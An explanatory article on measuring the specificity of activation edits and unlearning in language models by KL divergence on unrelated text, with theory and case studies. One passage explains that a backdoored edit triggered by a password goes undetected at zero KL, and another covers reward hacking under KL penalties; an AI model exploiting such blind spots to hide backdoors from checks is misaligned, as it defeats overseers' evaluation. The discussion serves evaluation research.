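# KL divergence on unrelated text as a measure of how specific an activation edit is

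## Activation edits, unlearning and next-token KL divergence

KL divergence on unrelated text measures the side effects of editing a language model. Researchers edit models by, for example, altering internal activations while the model runs or training it to lose some piece of knowledge. They then run the model with and without the edit on text unrelated to the edit's target, compare the two sets of predictions token by token, and average the differences into one number. Zero means that the predictions on that text did not change. The measure is easy to use because it needs no labelled answers or human judges, but it is less clear how much one can conclude from a small value.

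### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and their probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate text, the model selects a token from this distribution, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

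A language model turns text into a next-token distribution through dozens of layers of computation, and the intermediate numbers passed between layers are its activations. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) describe the usual design, the transformer. Each token becomes a long vector of numbers, which starts the residual stream. Each layer reads the current vector, computes a result and adds it back to the stream. A last step turns the final vector into the next-token distribution. Because the stream is a running sum, anything an experimenter adds to it at layer 14 is still there when layer 15 reads it.

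### Steering, ablation and unlearning

An activation edit changes these vectors while the model runs. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged, and it ends when the experimenter switches it off.

The simplest edit adds something. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the prompt "Love" and again on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. The difference is a steering vector. They multiplied it by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model processed an unrelated prompt. Without the vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, and with it the continuation was a declaration of love. Other methods average the difference over many labelled examples, which makes the vector depend less on the wording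 of one pair. In the notation of Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, the edit replaces an activation h by

h + αw

where w is the steering vector and α sets the strength of the push.

Directional ablation takes something away. If u is a direction of length one, the edit replaces h by

h − (h·u)u

and the result has no component along u. With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the edited activation is (0, 4). Goyal and Daumé describe one method of this kind, partial orthogonalization, which projects activations so that nothing of the chosen direction remains. The two operations differ in a way that matters for side effects. Addition with a fixed α pushes every activation equally hard, including activations on text where the concept never comes up. Ablation removes only what is there, so an activation with almost no component along u hardly moves.

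Unlearning permanently changes a trained model's weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. The training data consist of a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, on which its behavior should stay the same. In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) define the two aims in terms of the model's prediction error, which should rise far above its original level on the forget set without rising on other data. Unlearning is not strictly an activation edit, but the same KL divergence check for side effects works as long as someone has kept a copy of the original model.

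### Why an edit needs two measurements

The first thing to measure is whether an activation edit achieved its aim, such as making the model more honest or removing hazardous knowledge. Goyal and Daumé call this efficacy. The second is specificity, the degree to which the edit changes its target and nothing else. Either is easy to satisfy alone. A steering vector of length zero is perfectly specific, but it has no effect. A model that outputs gibberish would get a perfect score on a careless test of unlearning, because it never reveals a dangerous recipe.

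Some chat models refuse harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because they resemble harmful ones. An edit can reduce these refusals, but a test of efficacy would show only that improvement. Goyal and Daumé therefore divide specificity into three parts: general specificity (whether the model still writes fluent text and keeps unrelated abilities), specificity on closely related behaviour (whether it still refuses requests that really are harmful) and robustness (whether it still refuses them when an attacker disguises them). KL divergence on unrelated text is a check of general specificity. Of the twelve steering methods and benchmarks they surveyed, eight included some check of general specificity and none included a check of robustness.

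A stronger edit tends to change the model's output on unrelated text as well as on the target, so comparing two edits on efficacy alone favors the stronger one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore compares steering directions only at strengths that produce the same KL on neutral sentences.

### KL divergence, with an example

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

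KL(P || Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

with the sum running over every token v. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. KL is never negative, it is zero only when P and Q are the same, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and has just read "She poured the coffee into the". An edit moves a tenth of the probability from "cup" to "mug".

| Token | Unedited | Edited | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
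|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) = +0.108 | 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.092 |
| mug | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.081 | 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.122 |
| sink | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.027 nats | 0.029 nats |

Forward KL is KL(unedited || edited), which weights each token by the unedited model's probability. Reverse KL swaps the two models. In both cases the sum is never negative, although individual terms can be.

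The order hardly matters here, or for small changes in general, but it can matter a great deal for large ones. If an edit changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.999 and 0.001, forward KL is 2.76 nats, because the edited model almost never produces a token that the unedited model produced half the time. Reverse KL is 0.69 nats, because it weights each term by the edited model's probability, so the second token adds almost nothing to the sum.

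Forward KL suits a test of preservation because it weights differences between the two models by the original model's probabilities. Wu and Zhou, who use it as a penalty during unlearning, point out that it punishes the updated model for giving low probability to what the original model was confident about. Felicio (2026) reasons the same way in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, a study of models shrunk to save memory. There, the original model's probabilities should provide the weights because the question is how far that model's own decisions have shifted.

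### The measurement, step by step

1. Choose a reference corpus, the texts on which to compare the models. Li and colleagues used part of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and Sadeghi and Becker used sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Run the unedited model over the texts and record its next-token distribution at each position to be scored.
3. Run the edited model over exactly the same tokens.
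4. At each of those positions, compute forward KL over the whole vocabulary.
5. Average over the positions.

The result is the mean per-token KL, (1/T) Σ KL(p || q), where p and q are the unedited and edited models' distributions at position t and T is the number of positions.

Step 3 requires teacher forcing, in which both models predict each next token of the same fixed text, regardless of what they would have generated themselves. If each model generated its own continuation, the texts would diverge at the first differing token, and the comparison from then on would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of different preceding text. Teacher forcing removes the second effect, but the measurement then doesn't cover the text the edited model would actually have produced. The fixed text need not come from a human, and in several of Felicio's test sets the original model generated it.

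Step 4 is awkward to carry out because the full next-token distributions take so much storage. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) used a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. Each stored distribution takes about 485 kilobytes, so a million positions need roughly 500 gigabytes. Keeping only the 60 most probable tokens at each position brings the total below half a gigabyte.

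### Choices that change the number

Two papers may both report "KL on unrelated text" when their values aren't comparable. One reason is that they may order the two models differently. Li and colleagues describe their measure as the divergence of the model's predictions "post- versus pre-intervention", which could mean either order.

Papers also report KL divergence in different units. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the coffee example comes to 0.027 nats or 0.039 bits, and the conversion is easy when the paper states its unit. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gives its results in bits per byte of text, so converting them to nats per token also requires the average number of bytes per token in that corpus.

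Studies also differ in which token positions they include. Sadeghi and Becker use only the next token after each of 200 neutral sentences. Felicio averages over every scored position in a sequence. Nikolić and colleagues also report a version that scores only the tokens of a model's answer, arguing that prompt tokens dilute the figure with predictions the model never had to make. Wu and Zhou sum over the tokens of a text instead of averaging, which is harmless in a training penalty but makes the value grow with the length of the text.

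Approximating KL from only the most probable tokens can be harmless or risky, depending on how the remaining tokens are handled. Felicio keeps the 64 most probable tokens and combines all the others into a single "tail" entry, and the full-vocabulary KL is typically 1.003 times as large. *GLASS* (2025), a paper on switching off parts of a model at run time to save computation, instead keeps the unmodified model's top 100 tokens and rescales both distributions to sum to one over that set. Rescaling can hide a large change. If an edit moves the three tokens in the earlier example from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.35, 0.1 and 0.55, the full forward KL is 0.45 nats. But if only the top two tokens are kept and rescaled, both models give them probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22, and the KL is exactly zero. Nikolić and colleagues guard against this by adding a fixed penalty whenever one of the original model's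 top tokens drops out of the other model's top list.

Very small KL values are also vulnerable to rounding error. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the KL functions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on pairs of nearly identical distributions. The standard formulas subtract almost equal numbers, which makes the rounding error large relative to the result. For simple families of distributions in 32-bit arithmetic, over 85% of the results were off by at least 1% once the true KL was near 10⁻⁷. In 16-bit arithmetic the same thing happened near 10⁻³. At still smaller divergences, about three in ten of the 32-bit results were negative, which is mathematically impossible. The usual advice is to reset negative results to zero, but this does not correct the positive errors. The steering literature does include values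 near 10⁻³. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, compare directions at 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats, and a reader comparing two values of that size should know the precision of the arithmetic used for each.

Even when all of these choices are matched, the model and corpus still matter. Felicio measured how often the most probable token changed across 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models. For a given KL, the number of changed tokens varied up to fourfold between combinations of model and corpus. When two compression methods came from different combinations and differed clearly in how many tokens they changed, the method that changed more tokens had the lower KL in 11% of cases. The relation was much tighter within a single model and corpus, so KL comparisons are reliable there.

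### Perplexity and cross-entropy

Older and more familiar measures score a model against the text itself. The surprise at a token is −ln of the probability the model gave it. Cross-entropy is the average surprise over a text, and perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. Lower is better for both. Many papers compare perplexity before and after an edit and treat a small difference as a sign that little has changed.

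The coffee example shows the weakness of judging an edit by the model's surprise at the next word, because the result depends on what that word is. If it is "mug", surprise falls from 1.61 to 1.20 nats and the edit looks like an improvement. If it is "cup", surprise rises from 0.36 to 0.51 nats and the edit looks harmful. If it is "sink", surprise stays the same and the edit seems to have had no effect. Forward KL is 0.027 nats in all three cases because it compares the full next-word distributions before and after the edit.

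Even averaged over a long text, the change in cross-entropy can differ from the KL divergence. If the text were sampled from the unedited model, cross-entropy would rise on average by 0.027 nats per token, which is the forward KL. If it were sampled from the edited model, cross-entropy would fall on average by 0.029 nats per token, which is the reverse KL. Human-written text follows neither model's probabilities, so rises at some tokens can cancel falls at others. KL is never negative at any position, so its values cannot cancel in this way.

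Turner and colleagues added a steering vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL and divided the model's perplexity with the vector by its perplexity without it. The ratio was 0.875 on sentences about weddings, a clear and intended improvement, and 0.994 on unrelated sentences. The second ratio suggests that the vector did not worsen the model's predictions on unrelated text, but the edit could have either barely changed the distribution or changed it substantially with little net effect on perplexity.

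KL has the opposite weakness, because it measures any shift in a model's predictions without distinguishing improvement from damage. An edit that corrects a model's mistakes on the reference corpus raises KL just as an edit that introduces mistakes does. Nikolić and colleagues saw this in 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, KL had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of benchmark answers that changed between right and wrong. Some of those answers had gone from wrong to right, and KL's correlation with the overall benchmark score was 0.00.

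## What a low KL guarantees in theory

Real edits produce small positive KL values, and a few theorems establish what those values guarantee. The strongest guarantee applies to single predictions on the text where KL was measured. It weakens quickly for whole answers and for kinds of text that are rare in the reference corpus.

### A single prediction

Take any set of possible next tokens, for example all the tokens that could begin a refusal, and call it an event. The edited and unedited models each give the event a probability. Total variation, or TV, is the largest gap between the two probabilities over all possible events. Pinsker's inequality limits it in terms of KL:

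TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

At 0.1 nats the right-hand side is √0.05, or about 0.22, so no event at that position can have changed in probability by more than about 22 percentage points. This limit still allows large changes. For example, if a model began its reply with a refusal half the time before the edit, an edit with a KL of about 0.1 nats could lower that to 29% or raise it to 71%.

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a short proof. Grouping the tokens into those inside the event and those outside it cannot increase the KL, because grouping only discards information that might help tell the distributions apart. With two outcomes left, some calculus shows that the KL is at least 2(P − Q)², where P and Q are the event's probabilities under the two distributions, and rearranging gives the inequality. No smaller constant would work, since two nearly fair coins come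 arbitrarily close to the limit. In the coffee example, where the edit moved a tenth of the probability from "cup" to "mug", the inequality allows a change of up to 11.6 points, and the actual change is 10.

Pinsker's inequality gives no information when KL is above 2 nats, because its upper bound on total variation (TV) then exceeds 1, the largest value TV can take. For that range, Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below 1 for every finite KL but is up to 1.4 times looser than Pinsker's when KL is small.

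| KL at one position (nats) | Largest change by Pinsker | Largest change by Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.01 | 7.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.1 | 22.4 points | 30.8 points |
| 1 | 70.7 points | 79.5 points |
| 2 | 100 points | 93.0 points |
| 5 | no limit | 99.7 points |

Percentage points can understate changes in rare events. Suppose the unedited model gives some harmful token a probability of one in a thousand. A forward KL of 0.1 nats allows the edit to raise that to about 10%, a hundredfold increase, while a reverse KL of 0.1 nats limits it to less than 4%. A token that the unedited model almost never produced adds almost nothing to forward KL, however common it becomes, so forward KL rises only because the other tokens lose probability.

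### Why the guarantee is still useful

Pinsker's inequality also covers graded scores. If every possible next token gets a score between 0 and 1, say for rudeness, the average scores under the two models can differ by no more than the total variation. The scoring rule may depend on the preceding text, so it could give 1 to the token that actually came next and 0 to the rest. The average score is then the model's accuracy when it samples.

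The result extends to a whole corpus because the average of the square roots of a set of numbers is never larger than the square root of their average. If the mean per-token KL is K, the average size of the change in the score over the corpus is at most √(K/2). For K = 0.01 that is 7.1 points, although single positions may change by more. The limit holds for every such score, including untested ones, whereas a benchmark covers only the questions it contains.

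This guarantee applies to probabilities, but a tiny change in them can change the output of a model that always picks its most probable token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, an edit can swap them with a KL of less than 0.00001 nats. A larger lead takes a larger KL to overturn. In the coffee example, "cup" leads "mug" by 0.5, so for "mug" to overtake it, at least one of the two probabilities must change by at least 0.25. By Pinsker's inequality, any such edit has a KL of at least 2 · 0.25² = 0.125 nats.

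### From one token to a whole answer

People usually care about properties of a complete answer, such as whether it is correct or whether it refuses the request. KL can compare models at that level too. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, treat each model as a probability distribution over all finite texts. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, and the logarithm turns a product into a sum. The KL between the two distributions over texts is therefore a sum over positions, a result known as the chain rule:

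KL(whole texts) = Σ E[KL at position t]

E stands for the average over the possible preceding texts, as the first model in the KL would write them.

An expected KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer. Pinsker's inequality then allows a total variation of 1.58, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. At this rate the inequality stops being informative after 200 tokens. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound still applies at 5 nats, but it allows a change of 99.7 points. So although 0.01 nats per token limits the change in the average next-token score to 7 points, it is compatible with almost any change in the whole answer, since all 5 nats could fall on the opening token that determines whether the model refuses. Keeping every property of a 500-token answer within 10 points would require a total of 0.02 nats, or 0.00004 per token.

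A divergence of five nats means that a text by the unedited model is typically about 150 times as probable under that model as under the edited one. This need not mean damage, because an edit could cause it through many small shifts in word choice, such as slightly preferring "large" to "big", without any reader noticing a difference.

The sum is valid only along text generated by the first model in the KL. For forward KL, the unedited model must generate the answers, and both models then predict each token of them. Total variation is the same in either order, so a small total also limits how much the edited model's own answers can have changed. Reverse KL works equally well if the edited model generates the answers. Web pages come from neither model, so multiplying a web-text average by the length of an answer gives no such limit. For example, a chat model might open nearly every reply with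 the same stock sentence, and an edit might alter predictions only after that sentence. If the sentence never occurs in the web corpus, the measured KL is zero, even though the replies may have become unrecognizable.

Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge this limit in their study, noting that they did not measure KL on the task prompts or over generated text. Two edits with equal KL by their measure may disrupt a task to different degrees.

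The correct total is harder to obtain because there are infinitely many possible texts. A simple estimate samples texts from the first model and averages the logarithm of the two models' probability ratio for each text. This estimate is right on average, but noisy, and it can even be negative. Amini and colleagues use the same sampled texts but compute the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position, then sum along the text. They prove that their estimate is also right on average and that its variance is never higher than the simple estimate's. In a test on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning toward positive film reviews, the variance was substantially lower. For someone who already measures mean per-token KL, the extra work is mostly generating the texts.

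### Behaviour on rare kinds of text

An average over a corpus constrains each kind of text in proportion to how much of the corpus it fills. Suppose that a share q of the scored positions triggers a changed behaviour. Write K₁ for the mean KL on those positions and K₂ for the mean on all others. The overall mean is

K = q·K₁ + (1 − q)·K₂

and since K₂ cannot be negative, K₁ can be as large as K/q but no larger. With K = 0.01 and q = 0.001, the triggering positions may average 10 nats. At 10 nats, a token that the unedited model was certain to produce could be down to a probability of 0.005%.

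| Share of the corpus | Largest mean KL there when K = 0.01 | Limit on the average change in a score there |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 nats | 7.1 points |
| 10% | 0.1 nats | 22.4 points |
| 1% | 1 nat | 70.7 points |
| 0.1% | 10 nats | none from Pinsker |

Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once q falls to K/2, or 0.5% of the corpus when K = 0.01. Many subjects that matter for safety are probably rarer than that in ordinary web text. Lowering K enough to protect them isn't realistic. To keep the average change within 10 points on text that makes up 0.1% of the corpus, K would have to be 0.00002 nats. That is fifty times smaller than the values at which Yang and colleagues found rounding errors of 1% or more in 16-bit arithmetic.

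A small sample may also contain none of the rare texts. If one sentence in a thousand triggers the behaviour and a researcher draws 200 sentences at random, there is an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that none of them is a trigger. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 sentences.

In the limiting case, the trigger never occurs in the corpus. For example, an edited model might behave exactly like the original until the text contains a certain nonsense password, then follow an attacker's instructions. On a corpus without the password, the KL is exactly zero at every position, and adding more text without the password doesn't change that. The zero is correct for that corpus, but an edit that changes only its intended target also has zero KL on text that doesn't involve the target, so the measurement cannot distinguish a precise edit from a hidden backdoor.

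Ordinary activation edits can have a milder form of this property. Directional ablation acts mainly where the removed concept is present, so most of its effects won't show up in a corpus that rarely contains that concept. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they rotated activations toward a direction instead of adding a vector. Their rotation acted only when the activation's angle to the direction met a condition, which happened less often on the neutral sentences than on the task text. Matching edits by their KL on neutral sentences was therefore an imperfect way to compare how strongly they acted on the task.

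### How KL grows with the strength of an edit

Doubling the strength of a small edit roughly quadruples its KL. The reason is that KL is zero when the strength α is zero and can never be negative, so α = 0 is the bottom of a smooth curve. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, and the first term that describes its rise is normally the square:

KL ≈ ½ F α²

F is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to a change in a parameter, here α. Forward and reverse KL share this first term, so the choice between them hardly matters for small edits.

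A language model computes a raw score, the logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If an edit adds α·m(v) to the logit of token v, then F is the variance of m over tokens drawn from the unedited model's distribution. F is zero when the edit shifts every logit equally, because the probabilities then stay the same, and close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the next token. It is large when the model gives substantial probability to tokens whose logits the edit pushes in different directions. The same vector at the same strength can therefore produce very different KL values on predictable boilerplate and open-ended prose.

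If the edit in the earlier coffee example adds α to the logit of "mug" alone, F is 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16, because the unedited probability of "mug" is 0.2.

| α | Forward KL (nats) | ½ F α² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 0.0033 | 0.0032 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 32 |

The square root of KL is thus the natural scale for small edits, since it grows in proportion to strength. Pinsker's inequality also contains this square root. A fourfold cut in KL, from 0.01 to 0.0025 nats, corresponds to half the strength and lowers the largest possible change in an event's probability only from 7.1 to 3.5 percentage points. Sadeghi and Becker interpolate in √KL to estimate a steering effect between two tested strengths. In the model Gemma, they found that ten times the strength gave about a hundred times the KL, consistent with this proportionality.

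*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves a version of the rule for steering vectors that are the difference between two average activations. The theorem is about cross-entropy in a simplified model that has learned the probabilities of its training data perfectly, so the rise in cross-entropy is exactly the forward KL. The paper concludes that steering always harms performance, but this depends on perfect training. In a real model, a small push could correct some errors, as Turner and colleagues' wedding vector may have done on unrelated sentences. KL is always lowest when there is no edit, however well the model is trained.

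The square rule fails for strong edits. In the table, KL ends up growing roughly in proportion to α. In a real transformer it eventually stops growing, because the last step rescales the final activation to a standard size before computing the logits. If the added vector is far larger than the rest of the activation, only its direction remains after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the model's output then no longer depends on the prompt. They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text in eleven models, from a small GPT to recent ones. Plotted against steering strength, it formed a U-shaped curve around zero that levelled off for very strong steering in either direction.

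In the theorem, most tokens that belong to the target concept first gain probability and then lose it as a few others come to dominate, and the experiments showed the same pattern. An effect measured at one strength therefore can't be extrapolated far. A simple check is to double the strength and see whether KL rises about fourfold. In the table, it does between strengths 0.1 and 0.2, but it rises only 2.25-fold between 10 and 20.

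### Scores without an upper limit

The results about averages so far apply to scores between 0 and 1. If a score has no upper limit, its average can rise enormously while KL stays tiny, because a very rare output can have a very large score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn a high reward from a second model that has learned to imitate human judgments. Developers usually add a penalty for KL from the model before training, hoping that a model that stays close to its starting point will not exploit errors in the reward.

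The reward U is the true utility V plus an error X. The result depends on how often extreme values of these quantities occur in the original model's output. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. By the theorem, if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target M, however high, and any KL bound, however small, some model has an average reward above M and a KL below the bound. When the heavy tail comes from the errors and the true utility is light-tailed, utility in the limit is no better than the original model's.

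The proof constructs such a model by choosing a high cut-off t and raising the total probability of texts with a reward above t to c/t. Because these texts all have rewards above t, the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t rises. For an exponential tail, ln(1/p) grows at the same rate as t, so the KL does not approach zero. The table shows the calculation for c = 10, where the average reward rises by about 10 or more in every row.

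| Original probability of a reward above t | Cut-off t | New probability | KL(new ‖ original) | KL(original ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 0.01 nats |
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 0.00001 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 nats | 0.01 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 nats | 0.00001 nats |

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if utility is light-tailed, a given KL limits how far its average can move, and the movement goes to zero as KL does. Their result uses reverse KL (the fourth column), which puts the trained model first and is computed over text that the trained model writes. Forward KL (the last column) is the usual choice for checking an edit, but a low forward KL does not limit the change in average utility, even when utility is light-tailed. The outputs that raise the average are ones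 that the original model almost never produced, so they add very little to forward KL.

The theorem shows that a bad low-KL model exists, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary RLHF training would more likely drive up both reward and KL than find it. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, the rewards from one, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normal and so light-tailed, although its results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme rewards found nothing worth exploiting, because producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Light tails alone don't rule out a bad outcome, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty lets utility grow without limit when error and utility are both light-tailed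 and independent, but they consider independence unlikely in real reward models.

The mathematical core of the result applies to any edit, because it compares two distributions regardless of how the second was produced. If the harm from a model's answers is heavy-tailed, with a few answers far worse than all the others together, then a low KL in either order does not limit the average harm. Pinsker's inequality still applies to a score with fixed limits, so a low KL does limit how much the edit can change that score's average.

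There is less reason to expect the worst case from a steering vector than from RLHF, which rewards a model for finding extreme outputs. A steering vector computed as the difference between two averages involves no such search, so it would reach the worst case only by accident. The risk increases when someone tries many vectors, layers and strengths and keeps the best-scoring edit below a KL limit, because this selection favours errors in the score that the KL fails to detect.

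## KL measured on steered models

Two 2023 studies brought these measurements to activation steering. Li and colleagues measured KL on web text to help choose an edit's strength. In *Activation Addition*, an earlier version of the paper with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) measured KL on a small set of prompts. They relied mainly on perplexity for unrelated text.

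### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues wanted LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to give more truthful answers. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions like "What happens if you smash a mirror?" that invite common misconceptions.

Their edit acts on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has many heads, and each head computes a short vector that the layer then adds, after a fixed transformation, to the residual stream. For every head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. Many probes did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They kept the K heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token, replaced each one's output a by

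a + ασθ

where θ is a direction associated with truth, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength. With α = 20, the edit pushes each head by twenty standard deviations. The push doesn't depend on the text, so the edit amounts to adding one constant vector per layer. It acts just as strongly on a news article as on a trick question.

A model can be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. As they raised α, this product rose and then fell. To measure the edit's effect on unrelated text, they also computed cross-entropy and KL on part of OpenWebText. They chose 48 heads and α = 15 by weighing several scores together, without setting a fixed limit on KL.

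They then compared several directions and several ways of choosing where to edit, each at its own best strength.

| Edit to LLaMA-7B | α | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.6% | 30.5% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random directions | 20 | 32.3% | 31.2% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 34.7% | 33.4% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Probe direction | 15 | 36.3% | 34.8% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
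| Difference of means | 20 | 45.1% | 42.3% | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| All heads | 5 | 37.1% | 35.4% | 2.19 | 0.08 |
| Single coordinates | 15 | 55.3% | 39.2% | 4.01 | 1.95 |

Contrast-consistent search finds a direction from pairs of true and false answers without labels for which answer is true. The difference of means points from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. The methods in the last two rows are alternatives to selecting heads. One edits every head, and the other edits individual coordinates, chosen by the size of their coefficients in a single large probe.

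The difference of means gave the best combined score, but its KL was more than four times that of the probe direction. Because the directions were applied at different strengths, the table can't show which one gains more at the same KL. Comparisons at equal KL, like those of Sadeghi and Becker, address that problem.

The KL of the best edit also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.066 over five runs, compared with 0.005 for the probe direction. In a separate experiment that used only 5% of the questions to find the directions, the method had a KL of 0.40.

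### Whether 0.27 is a large KL

Pinsker's inequality converts KL into a limit on how much next-token predictions can change. If the figures are in nats, the usual unit for cross-entropy, a mean KL of 0.27 means that the average of any next-token score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 37 percentage points on that text. For the random directions, with a mean KL of 0.02, the limit is 10 points. The actual changes may be far smaller.

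Cross-entropy on the same text is easier than KL to relate to familiar differences between models. The best edit raised it from 2.16 to 2.41, which increases perplexity from 8.7 to 11.1. Li and colleagues also report 2.56 for Alpaca and 2.63 for Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. By this measure, the edit worsened LLaMA's predictions of web text less than instruction training did, and many people consider that training an improvement.

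The edits to Alpaca and Vicuna look larger by the same comparison. Editing raised Alpaca's combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%, with a KL of 0.61, and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%, with a KL of 1.41. Vicuna's cross-entropy rose by 0.73, about half the KL. For the best edit to plain LLaMA, the two numbers were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.27. Cross-entropy alone would understate how far the edit moved Vicuna's predictions.

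A third option is to test abilities directly. Li and colleagues applied the edit, without retuning it, to three other question sets. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects. The edit clearly did not ruin the model's knowledge, but all three tests used multiple choice, as part of TruthfulQA does, so they provide little evidence about long answers or conversation.

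The same edit looks different on each of the three scales, and none of them gives a threshold for unacceptable KL. The 0.27 is easiest to interpret when compared with the result for another edit on the same text.

### KL in the GPT-2-XL study

Turner and colleagues used GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Unlike Li and colleagues, they normally added their vector only at the first few tokens of a prompt. The edit affected later tokens indirectly, through attention to the altered activations.

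Turner and colleagues used KL in two places, first to compare a meaningful vector with a random one. They took the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20, drew a random vector and scaled it to match the anger vector's length at each position. They ran dozens of prompts through the model with the anger vector, with the random vector and with neither. On most prompts, forward KL was lower for the anger vector than for the random one. They concluded that the anger vector has more targeted effects.

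The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. KL measures the total size of a shift, not which tokens' probabilities changed, so a vector with a weak effect can have the same KL as one with a narrow effect. They also scaled the random vector to match the anger vector at a coefficient of 1, but their examples of angry text used a coefficient of 10. At 1, the anger vector is about as long as the activation it is added to, and at 10 it is nearly ten times as long. When they added a random vector of that greater length, the text changed noticeably (the model began to refer to Shrek as "she") but stayed about as coherent as before.

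The second use was a breakdown of KL by token for a single prompt, "I'm excited because I'm going to a". With a vector for " weddings" minus a space, added at layer 16, the token " wedding" contributed 0.781 nats. The next largest contribution, 0.024 nats, came from " br", which can begin "bridal". The tokens after these, such as " church" and " ceremony", each contributed 0.004 nats or less. The team found a similar pattern in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters.

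This is good evidence that the vector had the intended effect on this prompt, but it isn't a test of side effects, since a wedding is a natural continuation of the prompt. The order of the two models also determines the sign of each token's term. The breakdown used reverse KL, in which tokens that gain probability have positive terms and tokens that lose it have negative ones, so a list of the largest terms contains only tokens that gained. In forward KL, the terms for " game", " show", " movie" and " conference", which all lost probability in the same experiment, would be positive, and the term for " wedding" would be negative.

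### Random vectors of equal length

A random vector of the same length is a poor baseline unless the researcher chooses it carefully. The baseline is meant to show how much the model reacts to any edit of that size.

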